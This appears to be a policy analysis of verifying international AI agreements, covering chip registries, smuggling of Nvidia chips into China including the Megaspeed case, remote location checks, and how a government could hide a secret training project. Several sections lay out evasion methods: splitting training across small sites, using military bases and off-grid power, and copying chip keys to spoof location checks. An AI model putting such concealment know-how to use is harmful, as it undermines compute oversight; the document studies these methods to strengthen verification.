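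The public doesn't know how small a data center an intelligence agency could find, but even commercial images would give a rival plenty of notice of a large one. The first building at Horinger began operating 20 months after land clearing started, and the first at Ulanqab did so after 15. A rival who noticed the clearing would have had more than a year to find out what the buildings were for.

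## Tracking AI chips from factory to owner

Inspectors can use satellites and utility records to find large data centers, but these methods work poorly for small ones. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI therefore put more weight on counting chips than on finding buildings. If inspectors know where nearly all AI chips are and what they are being used for, few can be left for a secret project.

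Their main worry about detecting data centers is distributed training, in which a developer trains one model across several sites. A project that needs 100,000 H100s could put 5,000 at each of twenty sites. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, which is below the level at which satellite images can reliably detect it. Splitting the work might raise the cost by 30%, but a government that wanted to break a treaty could easily afford that.

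Tracking data centers would also cover much computing that a treaty would not regulate. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, more than 80% of the electricity used by data centers went to work other than AI. Some data centers hold classified government networks, which no country wants foreigners to inspect. AI chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 factories.

Scher and Thiergart would also look for the buildings that house the chips. They think this might be enough on its own if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered.

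### Where a count is possible

An AI chip starts as a pattern that a lithography machine prints on a disc of silicon, called a wafer. A packaging plant then joins the processor and fast memory from other factories side by side in one unit. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips but don't own the factories. Server makers build the finished chips into computers, which they sell to cloud companies directly or through distributors.

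| Step | Who does it | What an inspector could count |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML alone, for the most advanced | Machines sold and where they are |
| Chip factories | TSMC, for about 90% of the most advanced AI chips | Wafers, and processors cut from them |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, for nearly all of it | Memory stacks |
| Packaging | Mostly TSMC, plus a few contractors | Finished chips |
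| Designers | Nvidia, with Google, Amazon, AMD and a few others | Chips ordered and sold |
| Server makers | Roughly a dozen large ones | Servers, with serial numbers |
| Resellers | Unknown | Only what they choose to report |
| Owners | Unknown, from cloud giants to universities | Chips on the premises |

The best place to start a register is probably the packaging plant. Starting earlier would mean counting processors that turn out to be faulty, and soon after packaging the chips spread out among many companies and countries. Inspectors could also compare the number of chips a plant reports with the number of memory stacks it receives. Each H100 uses five stacks, so a plant that received 500,000 stacks and reported only 80,000 chips would have to account for the other 100,000 stacks.

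A chip registry would work like a land registry. The first owner would register each chip and its location, and every later sale would need a new entry. Inspectors would visit and check a random sample. Suppose an owner has declared 10,000 chips and 1% of them are missing. An inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, provided nobody has replaced the missing chips with convincing fakes.

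Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up such a registry in less than a year. The hard part would be registering the millions of chips already sold, because nobody has kept a central record of them.

### US export controls as a test

The largest attempt to control where AI chips go is the US effort to keep the best ones out of China. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a license to send them there. According to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) by C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates smuggling and other illicit trade, the US government denies these licenses by default, with some exceptions. The government tightened the rules in October 2023. For a few months in 2025, it also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules.

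These rules test only part of what a treaty would need. They forbid sending chips to certain places, but they don't require anyone to know where every chip is. They also apply while Chinese companies badly want the chips and China's government does not ban their sale. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found only limited smuggling but warned that it might grow, which it later did.

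Buyers smuggle AI chips into China by routes commonly used for other contraband. They set up companies in third countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, order servers as if for local use, and ship some or all of them on. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

### Estimates of the smuggling

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so every total is an estimate from a model. One of the first came from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It simulated smuggling through shell companies that buy small batches from resellers and through real cloud companies that buy large amounts and send on a portion. Its median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips supplied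 about 10% of the computing capacity for training AI that China gained that year.

CNAS also found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Taken at face value, the advertisements implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but several sellers may have advertised the same chips, and some may have had no chips to sell.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers 2024 and 2025 and approaches the question from both ends of the trade:

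- Chips leaving legal channels. Epoch AI listed every case it could find in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then allowed for false allegations, for chips that never reached China and, above all, for smuggling that nobody noticed. It assumed that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of the total, with a range of 10% to 80%.
- Chips for sale in China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by how much each one sells, then added something for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. A single seller might handle anything from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

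| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI, chips leaving legal channels | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100e | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, chips for sale in China | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100e | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

(H100e stands for H100-equivalents.) The combined median is about a third of all the AI computing capacity in China and 3% of the world's. It equals about 60% of Colossus 2's capacity, although the smuggled chips went to many different buyers.

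These estimates share a lot of evidence, so their close agreement is only weak support for them. Epoch AI's model of sellers draws heavily on the one by CNAS, and the same chips can appear both in an indictment and in a Chinese shop. The assumption that a quarter of smuggling gets noticed comes partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true figure were 10% or 80%, the total would be very different. I trust the estimates enough to believe that smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips, but not to give a more exact number.

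Customs records offer another check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but customs records often disagree for more ordinary reasons.

In *Covert Compute*, C4ADS (2026) searched public documents for individual chips. It found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought as part of larger contracts between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that had passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China. That sum is less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. Public documents can prove that smuggling happens, but searching them uncovers very little of it.

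### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000 chips

Two alleged schemes account for about 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of cases. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed many of them on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and shows how hard it can be to find out where some chips are.

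By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion. Nvidia's staff visited its sites and cataloged equipment containing about 86,000 chips. That left about 50,000 unaccounted for, more than enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days. Nvidia told Bloomberg in November that its checks had found everything where it should be. In December, it said it had since visited more warehouses and found the missing hardware, but it didn't say how many chips were there.

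*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes further findings that Bloomberg published in November 2026. Nvidia had told US officials that Megaspeed bought 50,000 fewer chips through Nvidia's hardware partners than it actually did. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia claimed to have visited said they had no Megaspeed equipment. Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, apart from parts and replacements that the government allowed. But Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips that November.

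Later the same month, Bloomberg reported that a rack of GB300s was in a Shanghai data center linked to a former Megaspeed executive. Bloomberg traced the rack to the server maker Gigabyte, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). The company that had pledged the rack as loan collateral called its dealings with Megaspeed ordinary business.

In 2025, Nvidia told the Financial Times that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, accepted that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed a supply chain in which the chips pass to "our customers'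 customers' customer". New servers often sit in boxes for weeks or months before installation, and Megaspeed had stopped Nvidia from looking in all the boxes. Huang said that Nvidia had broken no export rules and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything, but was still investigating.

The government's inquiry has been slow. The Commerce Department, which enforces the export rules, halted its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to a New York Times report described in Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) gives a more innocent reason, that the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause. The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control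 investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). By November 11, nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Inspectors wouldn't have to open so many boxes if the chips could show where they were. The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took:

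maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply in 10 milliseconds. Light travels 3,000 kilometers in that time, and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometers away. Hainan island, in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland. A smuggler could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip look farther away.

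The method gives a rough location at best. Each millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometers to the possible distance, and signals in cables travel more slowly than light in empty space and rarely take the shortest route. Replies to several servers narrow the area enough to tell Malaysia from China if there are servers nearby, but not enough to identify a building.

The greatest weakness is the secret key. Anyone who copied it could put a cheap device in Singapore to respond in place of a chip in Shanghai. The H100 already has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would stay secret if a determined government had the chip. They expect chips with better protection to take at least two years to develop. A quicker alternative is to seal each existing chip in a tamper-proof case with a small secure processor, which might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and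 install. Inspectors would need physical access to each chip to do this, so it wouldn't help with chips they had lost track of.

Chips also can't respond to checks while they are boxed up or in a data center with no outside connection. If the rules excuse chips that don't respond, a smuggler can claim that missing chips are in storage, but without that exception, honest owners will have to explain many false alarms.

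CNAS aims more modestly to catch commercial smugglers. It suggests that US export licenses require foreign buyers to prove regularly that their chips are not in China. Software on existing chips could provide this proof. A government might be able to defeat the software, but most smugglers would find it a serious nuisance, and officials would learn which sellers' chips kept disappearing.

### The Chip Security Act

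Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing whether anyone has diverted them. The bill leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department, which could accept inspections or written assurances from companies instead of timed signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced. An owner who knew the date could bring chips back for the inspection. The bill would also give the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

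The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays, but customers would choose whether to install it, so smugglers could leave it off.

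On December 3, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). By December 8, the House's annual defense bill included the Chip Security Act, and Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

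Even a perfect location check would not show who was using the chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and US rules generally allow it. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates exclude these rented chips.

### Chips made in China

American sales records also don't cover the chips that China makes for itself. Huawei designs the best-known ones, the Ascend series, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes many of them. SMIC can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so it uses an older kind, which more than one company sells. Foreign governments can try to estimate SMIC's output from the machines and memory that China imports, but they can't count chips at the factory unless China lets them in.

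This mattered less a few years ago. By early 2025, CNAS had traced 22 notable models to purely Chinese developers and known hardware, and only two of them had used Chinese chips. Based on Epoch AI's figures, China's legal chip imports and domestic production totaled about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs better information about who buys computing power before it can know how China uses that power.

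TSMC's own factories are not a perfect checkpoint either. TSMC made some of Huawei's Ascend chips, and by 2025 the US government was investigating how that had happened. TSMC could presumably say exactly how many chips it had produced, but a production count doesn't show who ends up with the chips if the named customer is buying for someone else.

### Weak enforcement or a limit on tracking

Much of the recorded smuggling seems to result from weak enforcement. The United States had no register of chips and didn't require owners abroad to report each resale. By CNAS's figures, smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported deals, while the bureau that enforces the export rules had about $55 million a year for that work. In the Megaspeed case, import records and Nvidia's inspections were enough to reveal a gap of 50,000 chips. An official assigned to compare the two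 every few months could have found it much sooner.

Other failures would be harder to fix with money. A register can show that a chip is missing, but not where it has gone, and a rack of servers is easy to hide. Smugglers can also fool inspectors. Gregory Allen, a policy researcher who testified to a House committee in 2025, described smugglers who learned of a coming inspection and passed off other machines as the ones they had sold. A government that wanted a secret stock of chips could go further than these private traders, by falsifying its customs records and turning inspectors away.

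If China joined a treaty, chips would be somewhat easier to track, because Chinese police would have to close the markets where resellers now operate openly. The treaty would help less with tracking chips that a government had set aside for itself.

Judging by the record of export controls, a serious registry could do much better than they have, but there is little reason to expect a complete count. Smugglers took about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity to China under a poorly enforced rule. The AI Futures Project's estimate that Plan A would locate 98.5% of chips therefore doesn't look absurd, though the two figures measure different things, since a chip can stay out of China and still be missing from every record.

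Any registry that began now would also lack a record of the chips already smuggled. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate for those chips differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is more than the whole of Colossus 2. If governments recorded every new chip at the packaging plant, the smuggled chips would make up a smaller share of the world's total each year, but they would still work, and better training methods would let their owners do more with them.

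## How large a secret project could be

A government that signed an AI treaty could declare most of its chips and hide the rest. It could start preparing before the treaty took effect, when nobody was counting chips.

### Plan A's estimate

The most detailed public estimate of how much a government could hide is in a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before its deal with the United States starts, that it does so competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. The 80% interval for how much China could divert without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of cheating is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. American officials might still have strong suspicions that they couldn't prove.

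These small percentages still represent many chips, because the scenario's forecast for the start of 2029, the year of the deal, is about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The table applies the shares to that total. The last column shows the size of the training run each project could finish in a hundred days at 40% of peak speed.

| Case | Share of world total | H100-equivalents | Training run |
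|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 0.1% | 200,000 | 6.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Project in the scenario's cheating branch | 0.25% | 500,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Median estimate | 0.75% | 1.5 million | 5.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| High end of the range | 1.4% | 2.8 million | 9.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The median project would be about a third larger than Colossus 2. This figure doesn't account for the chance that somebody discovers the project after it starts. The authors think discovery is very likely even for the project with 500,000, though they have some doubt. Scott Alexander's figure of 1.5% hidden is twice the median and slightly above the top of the supplement's range.

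Evidence suggests these amounts are realistic. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is larger than the project in the cheating branch. Those chips belong to many buyers, and some will have worn out by 2029, but a determined government could collect the rest without taking any chip listed on a foreign register.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate from worldwide production that the largest hidden cluster could contain at most roughly a million AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a particular owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is about 5% of the total, so Plan A needs much better records than anyone has today. Growth in the world's computing power would help, because a million of today's chips will be a small part of it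 by 2029.

The weakest part of the estimate seems to be its assumption that American enforcement is competent. A year after Nvidia's inspectors failed to account for 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips, nobody had publicly established where they all were.

Even the project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would be enormous by today's standards. Its hundred-day training run would be more than three times the estimated size of Grok 4's and 1,700 times the limit in the MIRI treaty.

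The project would need about 700 megawatts of electricity if it used actual H100s, or about 400 for the same computing power with the newer chips at Abilene. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, and three more years at that rate would reduce the total to around 100 megawatts. It also notes that the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity. A government might therefore be able to power a secret site without connecting it to the public grid.

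### Whether such a project would need ten years

Plan A accepts that a hidden project might exist but depends on that project being slow. Astral Codex Ten says that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2031 if countries race openly, but if China cheats, its secret project seems to get there in about 2044, although it starts from much the same place in 2030. One baffled reader asked why one year's work should take so long, especially when the plan makes all legal research public and the secret project can read it.

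One of the plan's authors replied that progress depends heavily on compute. In an open race, about 100 million of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be used for AI research. The secret project would have only 500,000, about 1/200 as many.

That is a reasonable answer for a project of that size, but the result depends heavily on the size. On these figures, having 200 times less compute makes research about 14 times slower, and 14 is roughly the square root of 200. If the same relationship held for larger projects, one with the median 1.5 million would need about eight years, and one with Alexander's 1.5%, or 3 million, would need about six. These estimates are rough, because the AI Futures Project's own model is more complicated than a square root. But the plan delays superintelligence until 2040, and on these estimates a secret project of either size that began in 2030 would finish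 before then.

Better algorithms could also shorten the wait. In a discussion of the plan with the AI Futures Project, one critic argued that researchers will probably discover and publish a way to make superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another commenter thought this unlikely because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute. That fits the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the most important past invention saved more at larger scales. Plan A tries to reduce the danger by having the legal companies improve their systems mainly with more chips, which a secret project can't copy the way it can copy a published idea.

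Keeping the ideas from the public wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. The critic wanted American and Chinese officials stationed in each other's laboratories while the public learned nothing. Someone pointed out that both governments would then know about any very efficient method, and either could use it in secret.

A secret project of a given size may be more dangerous under a complete ban than under Plan A. One of the plan's authors compares the two cases for a project with 100,000 chips. Under Plan A, the project would gain its owner little because the legal companies would have far better systems. Under a ban, those companies would stop advancing. By 2040 the secret project might have made its methods 10 to 100 times more efficient than in 2030 and be only a few years from automating AI research. This is a serious problem for the MIRI treaty, which could last for decades.

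The date of the deal also matters. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can take over programming completely, and one author says a much earlier start would be even better. If governments waited until AI systems were already speeding up AI research, a hidden project would start much closer to its goal.

### Spreading the work over many sites

Half a million H100-equivalents in one building would be hard to overlook, so a government might spread them across several sites. This works badly for ordinary training, because the chips need very fast links between them.

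Distributed training reduces how much data the sites have to exchange. In one well-known method, DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for many steps. The sites then send each other compressed summaries of how their copies have changed, average the changes and continue training. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that a 100-megabit internet connection could be enough for these exchanges. The links inside a modern data center are thousands of times faster.

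Splitting training across many small sites makes it less efficient. The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and averaging many of them loses part of what each has learned. In Rahman's simulations, two small sites keep about 80% of the value of their compute, but a hundred keep only about a quarter. Small sites also lack the memory for a large model, so the developer has to either train a smaller model for longer than is ideal or split one model between several sites, which also loses efficiency. Rahman estimates that training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP over ordinary broadband costs about three times as much as training it in one place.

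Rahman works at MIRI and used the simulations to test the institute's proposed treaty. The treaty would leave groups of 16 chips unmonitored, and two such groups together could pass its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years, with less than $2 million of hardware. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost an estimated $3.8 billion, spread over about 4,700 sites.

That larger project would use about 75,000 H100s over two years to do the same amount of training that fewer than 4,000 could do in a single well-run data center. Its model would be much too small for the amount of training it received. Rahman calculates that an ordinary developer could match its quality with only 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about what GPT-4 took. Rahman concludes that distributed training can match current leading models even under the strictest proposed limits, but this calculation doesn't support that conclusion for very small sites.

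Nobody has publicly tried anything close to this. As of May 2026, the largest published model trained with DiLoCo or a similar method was Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about half the treaty's limit and a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Rahman's figures for thousands of sites come from experiments with at most 16 copies of much smaller models. Google and others are still improving the technique, so the true losses could be smaller or larger.

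Other proposals would exempt much larger groups of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list one that would start regulating at about the speed of 100 H100s and another at about 1,000. The US executive order of 2023 required reporting starting at about 100,000. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have to split into more than 31,000 groups to stay within the MIRI limit, but into only 500 to stay within a limit of 1,000.

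But a government that has decided to cheat has no reason to obey the limit. It could use bigger sites and its own fiber-optic cables. An earlier analysis that Rahman cites found it technically feasible to link 23 large data centers, with a combined 10 gigawatts of power, for a single training run. A more plausible secret project might have 50 sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each, and satellite detection becomes unreliable for sites of around that size.

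Splitting up a project also creates more sites that could be discovered. If each of the 50 sites had an independent 5% chance of discovery in a year, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would be found. To match a single big site with a 50% chance of discovery, the owner would have to keep the chance for each small site below 1.4%. Finding one site might not stop the training, because newer methods can continue when a site drops out, but it could lead investigators to the others through their suppliers or staff.

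### The odds of staying hidden

Suppose a rival has four ways to find a secret project, each with some chance of success in a given year: satellite images (10%), power records (10%), chip records (15%) and people such as spies and defectors (20%). These percentages are made up to show the arithmetic, since nobody has measured the real ones.

If the four methods are independent, the chance that all of them fail in one year is:

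0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.55

The project has a 55% chance of going undetected for one year, a 17% chance for three years, and a 0.3% chance for ten. Several weak detection methods can be combined into a strong one, provided they are independent.

The four detection methods probably aren't independent. A government that puts a data center on a military base makes the building harder to interpret from above, keeps its electricity bills away from the utility, and staffs it with people who could go to prison for talking. In the extreme case, the other three methods would catch only projects that human sources were going to expose anyway. The yearly chance of detection would then fall from 45% to 20%, and half of such projects would go undetected for three years.

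A secret project that stays hidden for one year is more likely to stay hidden the next. Suppose half of all secret projects are careless, with an 80% chance of discovery each year, and half are careful, with a 10% chance. The average chance of discovery in the first year is 45%. But most of the careless projects are found that year, so most of those left are careful and can stay hidden for a long time.

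| Chance of staying hidden for | Independent methods | Complete overlap | Half careful, half careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55% | 80% | 55% |
| 3 years | 17% | 51% | 37% |
| 10 years | 0.3% | 11% | 17% |

The last row matters most for Plan A. If a secret project needs ten years and the detection methods are independent, it will almost certainly fail. But if half of secret projects are careful, about one in six would last that long. An analyst who sees no sign of a secret project for several years should therefore feel less safe than the simple multiplication suggests.

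Connections between the methods can also help the rival. A defector can tell satellite analysts which building to photograph, and spies can use a gap in the chip records to work out whom to approach. The rival would then find the project sooner than if each agency worked alone.

How long the project has to stay hidden also depends on the treaty. A developer gains little from a very long training run if chips, methods and budgets are improving quickly, because somebody who starts later will overtake it. At current rates, Rahman puts the longest worthwhile run at about four and a half months. Under the MIRI treaty, where progress would be much slower, it would be about two years. A secret project could then train for longer on a small number of chips, but it would also have to stay hidden for longer. On the independent figures above, the project would have a 30% chance of staying hidden for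 two years.

Inspectors could also visit buildings at random. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that about 235,000 sites in the United States could house a group of 16 chips. If a secret network used 130 of those sites, inspectors would need about 5,400 random visits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, or fewer than 3,000 visits a year for roughly two years. A country could do that to catch a company on its own territory, but it is much harder to imagine one great power letting another do it. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia allowed each other 18 inspections a year.

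The same paper gives a simple rule for when a rational government would cheat:

chance of detection × penalty < chance of escape × gain

If a secret project has a 17% chance of staying hidden for three years, cheating makes sense only if the gain is worth at least about five times the penalty. If the chance is 37%, the gain has to be worth only 1.7 times the penalty. A government that expected superintelligence to permanently settle its rivalry with another country might value the gain at far more than either multiple, unless the penalty was severe.

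The 20% for human sources may be too high when the project is run by a state. Rahman rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programs as "high" against private groups but "low" against governments, whose staff may be beyond the reach of foreign rewards or promises of protection. Without the 20%, the imaginary project's chance of lasting three years would almost double, to 33%.

### What happened with secret weapons programs

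Governments have hidden large weapons programs from rivals who were looking for them. The table gives four well-known cases, with approximate dates.

| Program | Secret work began | Clear evidence came out | Years hidden | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | 1989 | 16 | A senior scientist defected to Britain |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | 1981 | 1991 | 10 | Inspectors entered after the Gulf War |
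| Iranian uranium enrichment | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | An exiled opposition group named a site |
| Syrian nuclear reactor | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Israel obtained photographs from inside |

Human sources were more useful here than Rahman's rating would suggest, even against very secretive governments, but they took a long time. The Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people and ran for 16 years before one of its leading scientists gave the West a detailed account. An anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in 1979 had raised suspicion, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

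The four programs stayed hidden for a total of 49 years, or about an 8% chance of discovery per year. At that rate, a project would have a 78% chance of staying hidden for three years and a 43% chance of staying hidden for ten. These odds are far better for the hider than those in any column of the previous table.

However, four famous cases are a poor sample. They leave out programs that intelligence agencies caught early and any that nobody has found. The dates also start with the first secret work, when there was little to see. Iran had been building its big enrichment plant at Natanz for only about two years when the opposition group exposed it. For a secret AI project that needs large buildings, the time from the start of construction is probably the better guide.

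International inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear center and checked the buildings and materials that Iraq had declared, while some of the secret work went on nearby. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how this failure led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. An AI treaty could include such access from the start. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly proposes checking declared data centers for hidden rooms.

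Allison and Herzog find that detection methods have tended to improve in bursts, after crises. For example, the discovery of an illegal trading network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan led governments to analyze shipping and trade records more closely. They warn that technologies useful for concealment improve more steadily, because companies develop them for commercial reasons. Methods for finding secret AI projects haven't yet been tested by a crisis, so their first serious failure may still be ahead.

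The Syrian case shows the limits of satellites. American analysts had seen the building, but Syria had disguised its shape, and the analysts didn't know it was a reactor until they saw the photographs from inside. They could similarly see a data center on a military base without knowing what it was.

The nuclear comparison is fairly good for chips. Allison and Herzog explain that monitors concentrate on the production of nuclear material because it requires large plants or releases detectable traces, while people can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory. Training a leading AI model likewise requires a great deal of equipment, but running a copy of the finished model requires very little. Inspectors have one advantage with AI because almost all of the best chips come from a few factories, whereas Iraq could build much of its enrichment equipment itself.

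The Soviet biological program may also be closer to AI because its equipment had both civilian and military uses. Much of the program operated under the cover of a civilian organization that made medicines and vaccines. A secret AI project could use a data center's ordinary civilian uses as an equally plausible cover.

The largest difference between secret nuclear and AI projects is how long they take. Iraq's program stayed secret for about ten years and still hadn't produced a bomb. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor before it could start up. Slow detection was enough in both cases because the projects were also slow. If a secret AI project had an 8% yearly chance of discovery and needed 14 years, as in Plan A's cheating branch, the chance of discovery before it finished would be about two in three. If it needed eight years, the chance would be about one in two. With better algorithms it might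 need only two years, and the chance would fall to about 15%.

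## Telling what a known data center is being used for

A company or government could break a rule on AI inside a declared data center, using chips that inspectors had already counted. A data center like Colossus 2 could be used to train a new model one week and to answer programmers' questions the next, and it would look much the same from outside.

The third claim is that an observer who has found a site can tell what its chips are doing. Whether that is true depends on how much access the observer has and on what the rule forbids.

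### Training, serving customers and research

During inference, such as when a model answers a question, the model makes a forward pass, which turns text into a prediction. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. For each token (a word or part of a word), inference takes about two operations per parameter and training about six.

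The extra work in training leaves physical traces. A chip used for training tends to draw more power and keep more in memory than one running a finished model, and it usually swaps results with neighboring chips after every step. With good access, inspectors could tell ordinary pre-training from a chatbot service fairly easily. Reinforcement learning, which companies use to teach models to reason and to work as agents, is harder to classify.

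In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference. Suppose a developer has a model try each problem 16 times and then trains it on the four most useful attempts, and all the attempts are the same length. For each parameter and each token of an attempt's length, inference takes 16 × 2 = 32 operations and training takes 4 × 6 = 24, so inference is 57% of the total. Chips are also less efficient at generating text than at training, because the model produces one token at a time. If they were half as efficient, inference would take 73% of the chip time. These numbers are invented, but they show how a training project can consist mostly of inference.

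A company can also use its own models to do research. An agent that writes code for the company's next model uses the chips in much the same way as one that writes code for a paying customer. The two jobs differ in who asked for the work and where the results go.

Some rules are therefore much easier to check than others. Inspectors can check a limit on total compute by multiplying chips by hours. A ban on training is harder to check because they have to tell reinforcement learning apart from serving customers. A limit on AI research is harder still because they need to know what each computing job was for.

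### What a cloud provider can see

AI developers rent much of their hardware, so cloud companies already hold some of the evidence. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, list what these companies can record about a customer's work:

- The number and type of chips, and how long the customer has them. The provider needs this to reserve the machines and send a bill.
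- Electricity use and data traffic, both between machines and in and out of the data center. Providers already collect this to look after their equipment.
- How busy each chip's processor and memory are. Tools for measuring this exist, and some providers use them.
- The customer's code, data and training settings. Providers don't collect these, because that would violate the customer's privacy.

From billing records alone, a cloud provider can calculate the most computation a customer can do. Someone who rents 5,000 H100s for 30 days can do at most 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of 16-bit arithmetic, so the provider can rule out a 16-bit training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the customer rents 50,000 H100s for 100 days, such a run is possible, and the provider needs other evidence to tell whether it is happening.

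To test how well a chip's routine readings show what it is being used for, Rahman and Tajdari ran 162 different workloads on nine models of Nvidia chip and took nine readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use. Collecting these readings doesn't reveal the customer's code or data or slow the chip down. A program that learned from the readings could tell training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

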